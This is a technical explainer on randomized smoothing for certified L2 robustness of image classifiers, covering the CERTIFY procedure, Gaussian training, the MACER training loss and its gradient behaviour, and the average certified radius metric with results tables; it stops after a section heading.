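# Training classifiers to maximize certified radius under randomized smoothing, and the average certified radius metric

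## How randomized smoothing certifies a radius

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, into one whose prediction provably cannot change when an attacker alters the input by less than a computable distance, called the certified radius. This radius depends heavily on how the network is trained. Since 2020, researchers have designed training methods to enlarge it, and have often compared these methods by the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over a test set.

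An adversarial perturbation is a change, too small for a person to notice, that an attacker adds to an image so that a network mislabels an image it had labeled correctly. Many defenses train a network to resist known attacks, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a given size, however it was produced. Randomized smoothing measures size by the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all pixel values. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

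### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

The method starts from a base classifier f, the trained network. Add Gaussian noise to the input x, independently in each coordinate and with standard deviation σ (the noise level), and f may give different labels to different noisy copies. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

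It has no weights of its own. To evaluate it, one runs the base classifier on many noisy copies and counts labels.

Write p_A for the probability that f gives a noisy copy its correct label, and suppose that this is also the most probable label, so that g is right at x. Write p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Earlier work had already proved that g must keep its prediction within some distance of x, but with loose bounds. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives the distance as

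R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. Since all the wrong labels together have probability 1 − p_A, the runner-up cannot have more than that. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives a simpler and slightly more cautious radius:

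R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With two classes, the smoothed prediction at a perturbed input x + δ stays the same as long as f gives the original label to more than half of the noisy copies around x + δ. The only known fact about f is its p_A around x, so the proof finds the classifier with the same p_A that gives the original label least often around x + δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It gives the original label around x + δ with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same bound instead from a limit on how fast a smoothed probability can change as the input moves.

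The bound is tight in the sense that nobody can certify a larger radius from the label probabilities alone, because the base classifier could be the flat-boundary one. But the certified radius is only a lower limit on robustness, and a given network may be much more robust than its certificate indicates. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier for which g never changes its prediction, yet the theorem certifies an arbitrarily small radius.

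When no label has a majority (p_A is below 0.5), the runner-up form of the radius can still certify an input, but the simpler form cannot. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, for example, the runner-up form certifies a radius of about 0.29, while the simpler form certifies none because Φ⁻¹(0.45) is negative. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain a drawback of the runner-up form in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. It needs valid confidence intervals for several class probabilities at once, and the standard correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for the image dataset ImageNet. They also found that some earlier work had divided it incorrectly. Most of the literature on training uses the simpler form, σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

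### The CERTIFY procedure

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, works on one input at a time:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as the guess for the smoothed prediction.
2. Draw N fresh copies and count how many of them get that label. N is the certification budget.
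3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on the label's probability, using the Clopper–Pearson interval for a binomial proportion. The chance that the bound lies above the true probability is at most α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The usual settings are N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, so for each input there is at most a 0.1% chance that CERTIFY returns a radius within which the prediction can change.

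Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier's most frequent label for the first batch of noisy copies of a frog image is "frog". If it then labels 95,000 of 100,000 fresh copies "frog", the raw proportion is 0.95 and the lower confidence bound is about 0.948. Since Φ⁻¹(0.948) is about 1.62, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.62, or roughly 0.81. Using 0.95 would have given 0.82, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by only about 0.01. If only 50,400 copies had been labeled "frog", still a majority, the lower bound would have been about 0.499 and CERTIFY would have abstained.

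Now suppose that all 100,000 copies come back as "frog". The radius is still finite. If the true probability were p, a run of N identical labels would have probability p^N, and this falls below α only once p drops below α^(1/N). The best possible lower bound is therefore α^(1/N), and no input can get a radius above

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

With the usual settings, α^(1/N) is 0.99993 and the cap is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the frog example. The cap rises very slowly with the number of copies, from about 2.5σ for 1,000 to about 3.2σ for 10,000 and about 4.3σ for a million.

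Below the cap, extra noisy copies make the estimate of p_A more precise but do not change p_A. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* that even unlimited sampling would only recover the true probability. A substantially larger radius at the same σ therefore requires a better base classifier.

The sampling is also slow. On a 2019 graphics card, CERTIFY took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, cut the time on CIFAR-10 from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 by sampling from an analytic approximation of the network's noisy output. Unlike CERTIFY, their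 method needs this approximation, and their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling, not the error of the approximation.

### Certified accuracy

To describe a whole classifier, one runs CERTIFY over a test set. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. At r = 0 this is simply the accuracy of the smoothed classifier on unaltered inputs, and plotting the share against r gives a curve that can only fall. Cohen and colleagues measured these values on the CIFAR-10 test set, with a 110-layer network trained separately for each noise level:

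| Radius r | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 61% | 55% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

The cap causes some of the zeros. At σ = 0.25 no radius can exceed about 0.95, so certified accuracy at 1.0 is zero however good the network is, and the plotted curve drops sharply just before that point. The rest of the table shows that more noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at small radii, because it destroys information that the network needs.

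No single σ is best in all cases, so it is hard to rank two classifiers by one number. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) address this trade-off in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by using a second smoothed model to choose σ for each input. They prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified region, and they still use CERTIFY for both models.

Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0, choosing the best σ for each radius. They certified only 500 images because certification takes a lot of computation. An accuracy near 50% on a sample that size has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between ImageNet results mean little.

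### Why the base classifier has to learn noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, whatever its architecture or training. For a network trained only on clean images, though, the radius is usually tiny or absent, because noisy copies of an input look unlike anything in the training set and p_A is therefore small. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has an L2 length of about 194, while the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is 1.9.

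In experiments, smoothing certifies far fewer images when the network was not trained on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, applied smoothing to a standard ImageNet network and certified 4% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy images. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the network trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0, below the 10% expected from random guessing, and 0.8% at radius 0.5. Training with noise raised these to 63.4% and 41.4%.

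The classifier itself does not need to handle noise. *Denoised Smoothing* put a trained denoiser in front of the unchanged network and treated the pair as the base classifier, which raised the 4% to 33%. Two years later, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, as the denoiser. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without training anything.

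The more common remedy, and the baseline for the methods that follow, is Gaussian training. At each step one adds fresh Gaussian noise to the training images and minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the result:

minimize over the network's weights: E[L(F(x + ε), y)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where y is the correct label, F(x + ε) is the network's vector of softmax probabilities and L is the cross-entropy. Cohen and colleagues justify this as an approximate way of raising p_A. Ideally one would maximize the logarithm of p_A for each training image, but p_A comes from counting labels, and a count has no useful gradient. Replacing each counted label with the softmax probability of the correct class makes the objective differentiable, and the negative of the cross-entropy on noisy images is then a lower bound on it. They train at the same σ that they later use for certification.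 In their tests a mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and training with too little noise seemed to hurt more than training with too much.

Later work often compares against two refinements, SmoothAdv and Consistency. SmoothAdv (Salman et al., 2019) searches at each training step for a perturbation that fools the smoothed classifier, then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image. It raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Consistency, which Jeong and Shin introduced in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), keeps Gaussian training and adds a penalty when the network's outputs on noisy copies of the same image differ from their average. The penalty works with as few as two copies per image.

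Neither method includes the certified radius in the loss. Cohen and colleagues had already suggested a more direct approach, training the base classifier to maximize certified accuracy at a chosen radius.

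## MACER: putting the certified radius into the training loss (2020)

In *MACER*, short for "maximizing the certified radius", Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) put the certified radius itself into the loss. They wanted a training method that needs no attacks, because each step of SmoothAdv's search for perturbations requires an extra backward pass through the network. Other researchers had already trained networks on certified bounds without attacks, but they computed those bounds by linear or convex relaxation of the network, which worked only for shallow networks. Randomized smoothing gives a radius for a network of any size, so the remaining problem was to express that radius in a form that gradient descent can increase.

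### Splitting the certified error

Ideally, training would increase the distance from each input to the nearest point the classifier labels differently. Nobody can compute that distance efficiently for deep networks. The problem is NP-hard for the L1 norm, and Zhai and colleagues think it very likely is for the L2 norm too. They therefore use a lower bound on the distance, the certified radius.

Fix a radius r. An input counts as a certified error if the smoothed classifier g mislabels it, or labels it correctly with a certified radius below r. The share of certified errors is therefore one minus the certified accuracy at r. An input cannot fall under both cases at once, so the error is a sum:

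1[R(x) < r] = 1[g(x) ≠ y] + 1[g(x) = y and R(x) < r].

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, y is the correct label, and R(x) is the certified radius, counted as 0 when g is wrong. Zhai and colleagues call the two parts the classification error and the robustness error. An input that g misclassifies adds nothing to the robustness error.

### Three conditions on the loss

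Gradient descent cannot minimize this sum, because the sum changes only in jumps. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a better-behaved function that one minimizes in place of the error. Zhai and colleagues set three conditions for it:

1. It is an upper bound on the error, so that a small loss guarantees a small certified error.
2. It is differentiable with respect to the network's weights.
3. It is numerically stable, meaning that neither the loss nor its gradient blows up during training.

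For the classification error they chose the ordinary cross-entropy. For the robustness error they chose a hinge loss, a function that falls in a straight line until it reaches zero and then stays there:

λ · max(r + m − R(x), 0) · 1[g(x) = y].

The margin m is positive, and the weight λ must be at least 1/m. If g labels x correctly but with a radius below r, then r + m − R(x) is larger than m, so the whole term is larger than λm. Since λm is at least 1, the term exceeds the error it replaces. The term is zero once the radius reaches r + m. The last factor limits the hinge to correctly classified inputs, so misclassified inputs contribute only cross-entropy to the loss.

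The claim that cross-entropy is an upper bound needs a small correction. At a mislabeled input, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy in natural logarithms is only guaranteed to be at least 0.69, while the paper's inequality requires at least 1. Using logarithms to base 2 would fix this, and it makes little practical difference because it only multiplies the term by a constant.

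### Why counted labels give no usable gradient

The hinge contains the certified radius, which depends on p_A. The exact p_A changes smoothly with the weights, but in training it is estimated by counting correct labels in a small sample of noisy copies. If the base classifier labels 14 of 16 copies correctly, the estimate is 0.875. A tiny change to the weights will almost always leave all 16 labels unchanged, so the estimate's gradient is zero. Occasionally a label flips and the estimate jumps by 1/16, and at that point the gradient is undefined.

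Some gradient estimators work with counted labels. Salman and colleagues tried an unbiased one on a related problem, finding the direction in which to perturb an input, but the resulting attacks were weak. The researchers suspected that the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

MACER uses soft smoothing instead. It averages the base classifier's softmax probabilities over the noisy copies and does not count labels. The softmax has an extra parameter β, the inverse temperature:

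F_c(x) = exp(β u_c(x)) / Σ exp(β u_j(x)), with the sum running over all classes j.

The u_c(x) are the logits, the network's raw scores for each class, and β = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. The soft smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest q_c, where q_c is the average of F_c over noisy copies of x. Since each F_c changes smoothly with the weights, so does the average, even when it is taken over only 16 noisy copies.

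Averaging the base classifier's softmax probabilities over noisy copies can give a different prediction from counting its labels. For example, with two classes, the base classifier might label 40% of the copies correctly with probability 1 and mislabel the other 60%, giving the correct class a probability of 0.45. By counting, p_A is 0.40 and the smoothed classifier is wrong, but the average probability is 0.67, so the soft smoothed classifier is right. A larger β reduces the discrepancy because it moves every softmax probability toward 0 or 1. At β = 16, the 0.45 becomes 0.04 and the average drops to 0.42, close to the count. As β grows without limit, the average converges to the count. Jeong and Shin describe β as a way to narrow the gap between the soft classifier in the loss and the counting classifier used for certification.

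A very large β brings back the original difficulty. If the correct class's logit leads by 1, then at β = 16 its probability is already within about 0.0000001 of 1, and small changes to the weights hardly move it. Salman and colleagues, who had used the same approximation with β = 1 to build the attacks in SmoothAdv, expected the optimization problem to become worse behaved as β rises. Zhai and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they used the large β only in the hinge term and the ordinary softmax in the cross-entropy.

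### The soft radius as a certificate

With averaged probabilities in place of counted ones, the radius becomes

R_soft = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_b)],

where b is the class with the highest average among the wrong ones. This is a valid certificate in its own right. Zhai and colleagues prove that when the soft smoothed classifier is correct at x, no perturbation shorter than R_soft can change its prediction.

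The proof uses Salman and colleagues' limit on how fast a smoothed probability can change. Averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then applying Φ⁻¹, gives a quantity that changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. This holds for a softmax probability as well as for a counted label, which is either 0 or 1. Moving the input by δ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(q_y) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the corresponding value for any other class by at most the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. The correct class keeps the highest smoothed probability as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than R_soft, which is σ/2 times the initial gap.

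The guarantee covers the soft smoothed classifier and not the one that CERTIFY evaluates, which counts labels. To use it on a real network, one also needs a lower confidence bound on q_y. The Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply, because averaged probabilities are not counts. Zhai and colleagues give two replacements:

- Hoeffding's inequality subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2N)) from the sample average. With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is about 0.006, so even a sample average of exactly 1 gives a radius of only about 2.5σ.
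- The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the sample. It is tighter when the variance is small, and at best it allows about 3.6σ.

With counted labels, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ. In the MACER paper's comparison on nine CIFAR-10 models, counting consistently gave larger radii than soft smoothing with the Bernstein bound. MACER therefore trains with soft smoothing and certifies with CERTIFY, which counts labels.

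The loss contains no confidence bound, so the soft radius computed during training is not a certificate, only a rough estimate from a few noisy copies of the input. The estimate is also biased, because it applies the nonlinear function Φ⁻¹ to a sample average. Salman and colleagues had accepted the same kind of bias in SmoothAdv and found that their estimator worked well in practice.

### The objective and the algorithm

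Write ξ for the gap Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_b), so that the soft radius is σξ/2, and let γ = 2(r + m)/σ. The complete MACER loss for one input is then

−ln q_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0) · 1[q_y is the largest average].

The radius r and the margin m now appear only through γ, so nobody has to pick a target radius in advance. The hinge term reaches zero when the soft radius reaches σγ/2. One training step goes as follows:

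1. Draw a minibatch of training images and make k noisy copies of each.
2. Run the network on all the copies and average the softmax probabilities for each image.
3. Select the images for which the correct class has the largest average.
4. For each selected image, find the runner-up class and compute ξ.
5. Add the cross-entropy of all images to the hinge terms of the selected ones, divide by the size of the minibatch, and take one gradient step.

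MACER has no inner loop that searches for attacks. Its objective, a classification loss plus λ times a robustness loss, resembles that of TRADES, a 2019 adversarial training method, but MACER's robustness term does not depend on any particular perturbed image.

With k = 1 and λ = 0, MACER reduces to Gaussian training. With more copies, the two differ slightly even at λ = 0, because Gaussian training averages the cross-entropies of the copies, while MACER takes the cross-entropy of the averaged probability. One badly misclassified copy therefore counts for less in MACER. For example, if two copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged cross-entropy is 1.20 and the cross-entropy of the average is 0.69.

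As an example, take an image at σ = 0.25 with an averaged probability of 0.90 for the correct class and 0.06 for the runner-up, and for simplicity use the same averages in both terms. Then:

- Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.06) is −1.55, so the gap ξ is 2.84.
- The soft radius is 0.125 × 2.84, or about 0.35.
- With λ = 12 and γ = 8, the hinge term is 12 × 0.125 × (8 − 2.84), or about 7.7.
- The cross-entropy is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11.

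The hinge term makes up almost all of the loss. If further training raises the two averages to 0.99 and lowers the runner-up to 0.006, the soft radius grows to about 0.60. The hinge term falls by 3.0 and the cross-entropy by less than 0.1. If the loss were cross-entropy alone, increasing the radius for this image would therefore barely reduce it for a network with these outputs.

The loss can be lower for a misclassified image than for a correctly classified one, because the hinge term applies only to correctly classified images. A misclassified image with averages of 0.30 for the correct class and 0.50 for a wrong one has a loss of 1.20, compared with 7.85 for the correctly classified image above. With two classes, raising q_y from 0.49 to 0.51 switches on the hinge term and increases the loss from about 0.7 to about 12.6. Gradient descent does not respond to this jump, because the algorithm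 fixes the set of selected images before it computes the gradient. The cross-entropy still pushes q_y upward on both sides of the boundary. But a network that misclassifies more images can have a lower loss, so the loss is a poor measure of training progress.

### Settings

Zhai and colleagues used the same γ and β throughout and adjusted the rest by dataset and noise level:

| Setting | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet, σ = 0.50 |
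|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies k | 16 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight λ | 12 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Hinge parameter γ | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Inverse temperature β | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Passes over the data | 440 | 440 | 120 | 120 |

For CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 they started with λ = 0 and switched to 12 once they had lowered the learning rate.

These values determine the radii at which the hinge is an upper bound on the robustness error. At σ = 0.25, γ = 8 gives r + m = 1.0, and λ = 12 requires a margin m of at least 1/12, so the bound holds for every r up to about 0.92. At σ = 0.50 with λ = 4, it holds for r up to 1.75. Both cover most of the range that CERTIFY can reach. The loss bounds the error of the soft smoothed classifier, and this bound applies to the counting classifier only to the extent that the two classifiers agree.

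To see what each parameter does, Zhai and colleagues changed one at a time on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The table shows some of the resulting certified accuracies:

| Change | Radius 0 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 16, λ = 12, γ = 8, β = 16) | 81% | 43% |
| k = 1 | 77% | 27% |
| λ = 0 | 82% | 32% |
| λ = 16 | 78% | 46% |
| γ = 2 | 82% | 26% |
| γ = 16 | 75% | 44% |
| β = 1 | 79% | 37% |
| β = 64 | 74% | 42% |

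Each setting has only one reported result, so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger differences fit the derivation. Accuracy at the large radius is much lower without the hinge (λ = 0) or with a hinge that ends at a radius of σ (γ = 2). Using a single noisy copy removes most of the benefit at that radius, since one copy gives a very poor estimate of an average. Intermediate values of β work best, where the soft average is close to the count but still has a useful gradient. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) later trained with the same λ = 12 and γ = 8 but averaged over 64 samples.

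The hinge requires only a network's outputs under noise, so it can be used on tasks other than image classification. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) added it to the reinforcement learning of a policy that steers four agents across a small grid. With adversarial training alone, the success rate under the strongest attack was 59.2%. Fine-tuning with the hinge raised it to 77.5% on average over three runs, though Ahmed also changed the fine-tuning slightly to encourage exploration. These success rates were measured against known attacks and are not certified. When Ahmed instead applied the hinge in a separate distillation step after training, performance on unperturbed inputs collapsed.

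### How the hinge keeps the gradient finite

The third condition, numerical stability, is the reason for using a hinge and not simply maximizing the radius. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ is

dΦ⁻¹(p)/dp = 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the density of the standard normal distribution. The density is small far from the center, so the derivative is large when p is close to 0 or 1. It is 2.5 at p = 0.5, 5.7 at 0.9, 38 at 0.99, about 300 at 0.999 and about 2,500 at 0.9999, and it has no upper limit. The steepness of this curve near 1 is also a starting point for the later criticism of ACR by Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*.

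Once ξ reaches γ, the hinge term is flat and its gradient is zero. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − q_y, so ξ is at least 2Φ⁻¹(q_y). While the hinge is active, Φ⁻¹(q_y) is therefore below γ/2, which keeps q_y away from 1. For γ = 8, q_y is below 0.99997 and the derivative of Φ⁻¹ at q_y is at most about 7,500.

Zhai and colleagues prove only that the derivative is bounded, using the weaker limit that Φ⁻¹(q_y) is at most γ. With γ = 8, that limit would still allow a derivative of about 2 × 10¹⁴, which is too large a bound to be useful in practice. The tighter argument shows that the hinge limits the derivative more than their proof suggests. The runner-up's derivative is also bounded, because the runner-up gets at least an equal share of the probability that the correct class leaves to the others.

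Setting γ = 8 ends the hinge at a soft radius of 4σ, above CERTIFY's usual cap of 3.8σ, so the hinge covers every radius that could appear in a test. With an ordinary softmax, the term would stay active for almost every correctly classified input, because an average probability above 0.99997 would require the true class's logit to exceed the others by more than 10 on practically every noisy copy.

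At β = 16, a lead of about 0.65 logits on every noisy copy is enough for the soft radius to reach 4σ. The loss has no confidence bound to cap the radius, so an input whose 16 copies are all clearly correct can pass 4σ in training and stop contributing to the hinge loss. One confidently misclassified copy prevents this, because it keeps the average probability of the correct class at or below 15/16 and, with two classes, the soft radius at or below about 1.5σ.

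The tests of γ suggest that some correctly classified inputs reached a radius of 4σ, where the hinge term becomes zero at γ = 8. If none had, raising γ above 8 would have added a constant to each active hinge term and left the gradient unchanged. But accuracy at radius 0 fell from 81% at γ = 8 to 78% at 10, 76% at 12 and 14, and 75% at 16. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of this decline, but probably not all.

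### How strongly each term pushes on the network

A derivative with respect to p overstates how much the hinge affects an easy input (one with p_A above 0.5). Training changes p through the logits, and the softmax flattens as p approaches 1, which offsets much of the growth in the derivative of Φ⁻¹.

A simplified case, which is not in the MACER paper, allows an exact comparison. Assume two classes, β = 1, and noisy copies that all give the correct class the same probability p. Raising the correct class's logit then changes p at the rate p(1 − p). The cross-entropy falls at the rate 1 − p, while Φ⁻¹(p) rises at the rate p(1 − p)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). With two classes ξ is 2Φ⁻¹(p), so the full hinge term has a gradient λσ times as large as that of Φ⁻¹(p). For λ = 12 and σ = 0.25 this factor is 3. The sizes of the gradients are:

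| p | Cross-entropy | Φ⁻¹(p) | Full hinge term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.9 |

As p rises from 0.6 to 0.999, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks by a factor of 400, while that of Φ⁻¹(p) only halves. For p close to 1, φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) is roughly (1 − p)Φ⁻¹(p), so the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p) is roughly 1/Φ⁻¹(p), which declines very slowly. Just before the hinge ends, at p = 0.99997, the gradient is still 0.24.

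Gaussian training therefore almost stops increasing an input's radius once the network labels its noisy copies with high confidence, while MACER continues to increase it. MACER is meant to do this, since the radius at p = 0.999 is still well below the cap. MACER also changes the balance between easy inputs and hard ones, those with p_A below 0.5. In the same two-class case, a mislabeled input with p = 0.1 gets a gradient of 0.9 from the cross-entropy and none from the hinge. That is 900 times the gradient of an input at p = 0.999 under Gaussian training, whereas under MACER the two gradients are about equal. MACER's gradient is largest, about 2.4, for an input that has just crossed to the correct side of p = 0.5, compared with 0.5 just before it crossed.

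In real training, unlike in this case, noisy copies of an image get different probabilities, and β is 16 in the hinge term. Each copy's contribution to the hinge gradient is proportional to βp(1 − p), where p is now the probability for that copy alone. When the correct class leads by 0.2 logits, this factor is 0.60 at β = 16 and 0.25 at β = 1. When it leads by 1.0, the factor is about 0.000002 at β = 16 and 0.20 at β = 1. The factor is the same when the correct class trails by these amounts. The hinge in MACER therefore acts almost entirely on copies close to the boundary between two labels, and the cross-entropy term has to correct the copies that the network confidently mislabels.

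## MACER's results and the spread of average certified radius as a score

To compare MACER with earlier methods, Zhai and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against radius. Such a plot ranks two classifiers clearly only when one of them is at least as good at every radius, and the curves of different training methods often cross. They therefore also reported a single number, the average certified radius:

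ACR = (1/n) Σ R(x_i), with the sum running over the n test images.

R(x_i) is the radius that CERTIFY returns for image x_i. It counts as 0 if the prediction is wrong or CERTIFY abstains.

ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. Suppose a test set has three images, one misclassified and the others with radii of 0.4 and 1.1. The ACR is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Certified accuracy is 2/3 up to radius 0.4, 1/3 from there to 1.1, and zero beyond that, so the area is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.5. The two are equal for any test set of n images, because an image with radius R adds 1/n to the height of the curve from 0 to R, and therefore R/n to the area.

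Jeong and Shin adopted average certified radius (ACR) in the same year to compare methods that trade accuracy against robustness differently. If we ignore CERTIFY's small error rate, ACR is a lower bound on a common measure of robustness, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. ACR values are comparable only at the same σ, because the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ.

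### The 2020 comparison

Zhai and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, as earlier work had done. For Gaussian training they used the models that Cohen and colleagues had released. Salman and colleagues had released hundreds of SmoothAdv models, and from these Zhai and colleagues picked the one with the highest ACR at each noise level. MACER had the highest ACR in all six comparisons:

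| Dataset | σ | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.538 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.491 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.458 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.544 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.720 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.863 | 1.003 | 1.008 |

MACER leads Gaussian training by a wide margin, but it leads SmoothAdv by only 2% to 3% at the two lower noise levels and by less than 1% at σ = 1.0. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small lead at σ = 1.0 to the strong noise, which makes both methods perform poorly.

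The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 differ far more than the averages:

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 65% | 54% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| SmoothAdv | 50% | 46% | 44% | 40% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 23% |
| MACER | 66% | 60% | 53% | 46% | 38% | 29% | 19% | 12% |

The MACER and SmoothAdv curves cross at radius 1.0. The area between them is about 0.09 in MACER's favor below that radius and about 0.07 in SmoothAdv's favor above it, so MACER's ACR is higher by about 0.02. MACER is 16 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images, so a user who mainly needs correct labels on those would choose it. A user who has to withstand perturbations of size 1.75 would choose SmoothAdv, because it certifies almost twice as many images at that radius.

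Part of this contrast comes from choosing the SmoothAdv model by its ACR. Jeong and Shin also tested a SmoothAdv model trained against attacks half as large. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 64.4% at radius 0 and 14.0% at radius 1.75, and in their test of both methods it was within two points of MACER's accuracy at all eight radii. Its ACR was 0.689, compared with 0.717 for the model with the highest ACR, whose accuracy at radius 0 was 53.1%.

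On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, MACER's curve also crosses that of Gaussian training. At σ = 1.0, MACER's certified accuracy was lower at radius 0 (89% against 95%) but higher at radius 2.25 (28% against 10%). Its ACR was higher, at 1.520 against 1.417.

### Training time and the longer schedule

Zhai and colleagues timed the methods at σ = 0.25, using one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

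| Dataset | Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian training | 31 | 150 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 1,990 | 150 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 504 | 440 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian training | 2,155 | 90 | 53.9 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 7,724 | 90 | 193.1 |
| ImageNet | MACER | 3,537 | 120 | 117.9 |

On CIFAR-10, a MACER epoch takes 16 times as long as an epoch of Gaussian training, as expected with 16 noisy copies of each image. It takes a quarter as long as a SmoothAdv epoch, because MACER does not search for attacks. MACER saves less time over the full training run, since it trains for almost three times as many epochs as SmoothAdv.

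The longer schedule could also explain MACER's higher ACR, so Zhai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 training with 150 epochs, which took 21 hours. At σ = 0.25 the ACR fell from 0.556 to 0.531, below SmoothAdv's 0.538. At σ = 0.5 it fell from 0.726 to 0.712, still just above SmoothAdv's 0.709. With the same number of epochs, the two methods had about the same ACR, but MACER trained faster.

The size of that advantage at σ = 0.5 is doubtful. The MACER paper gives 82.9 hours for SmoothAdv at both noise levels, but the model at σ = 0.5 used two noisy copies per image, compared with eight at σ = 0.25, so it should have taken much less time.

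### How the settings change ACR

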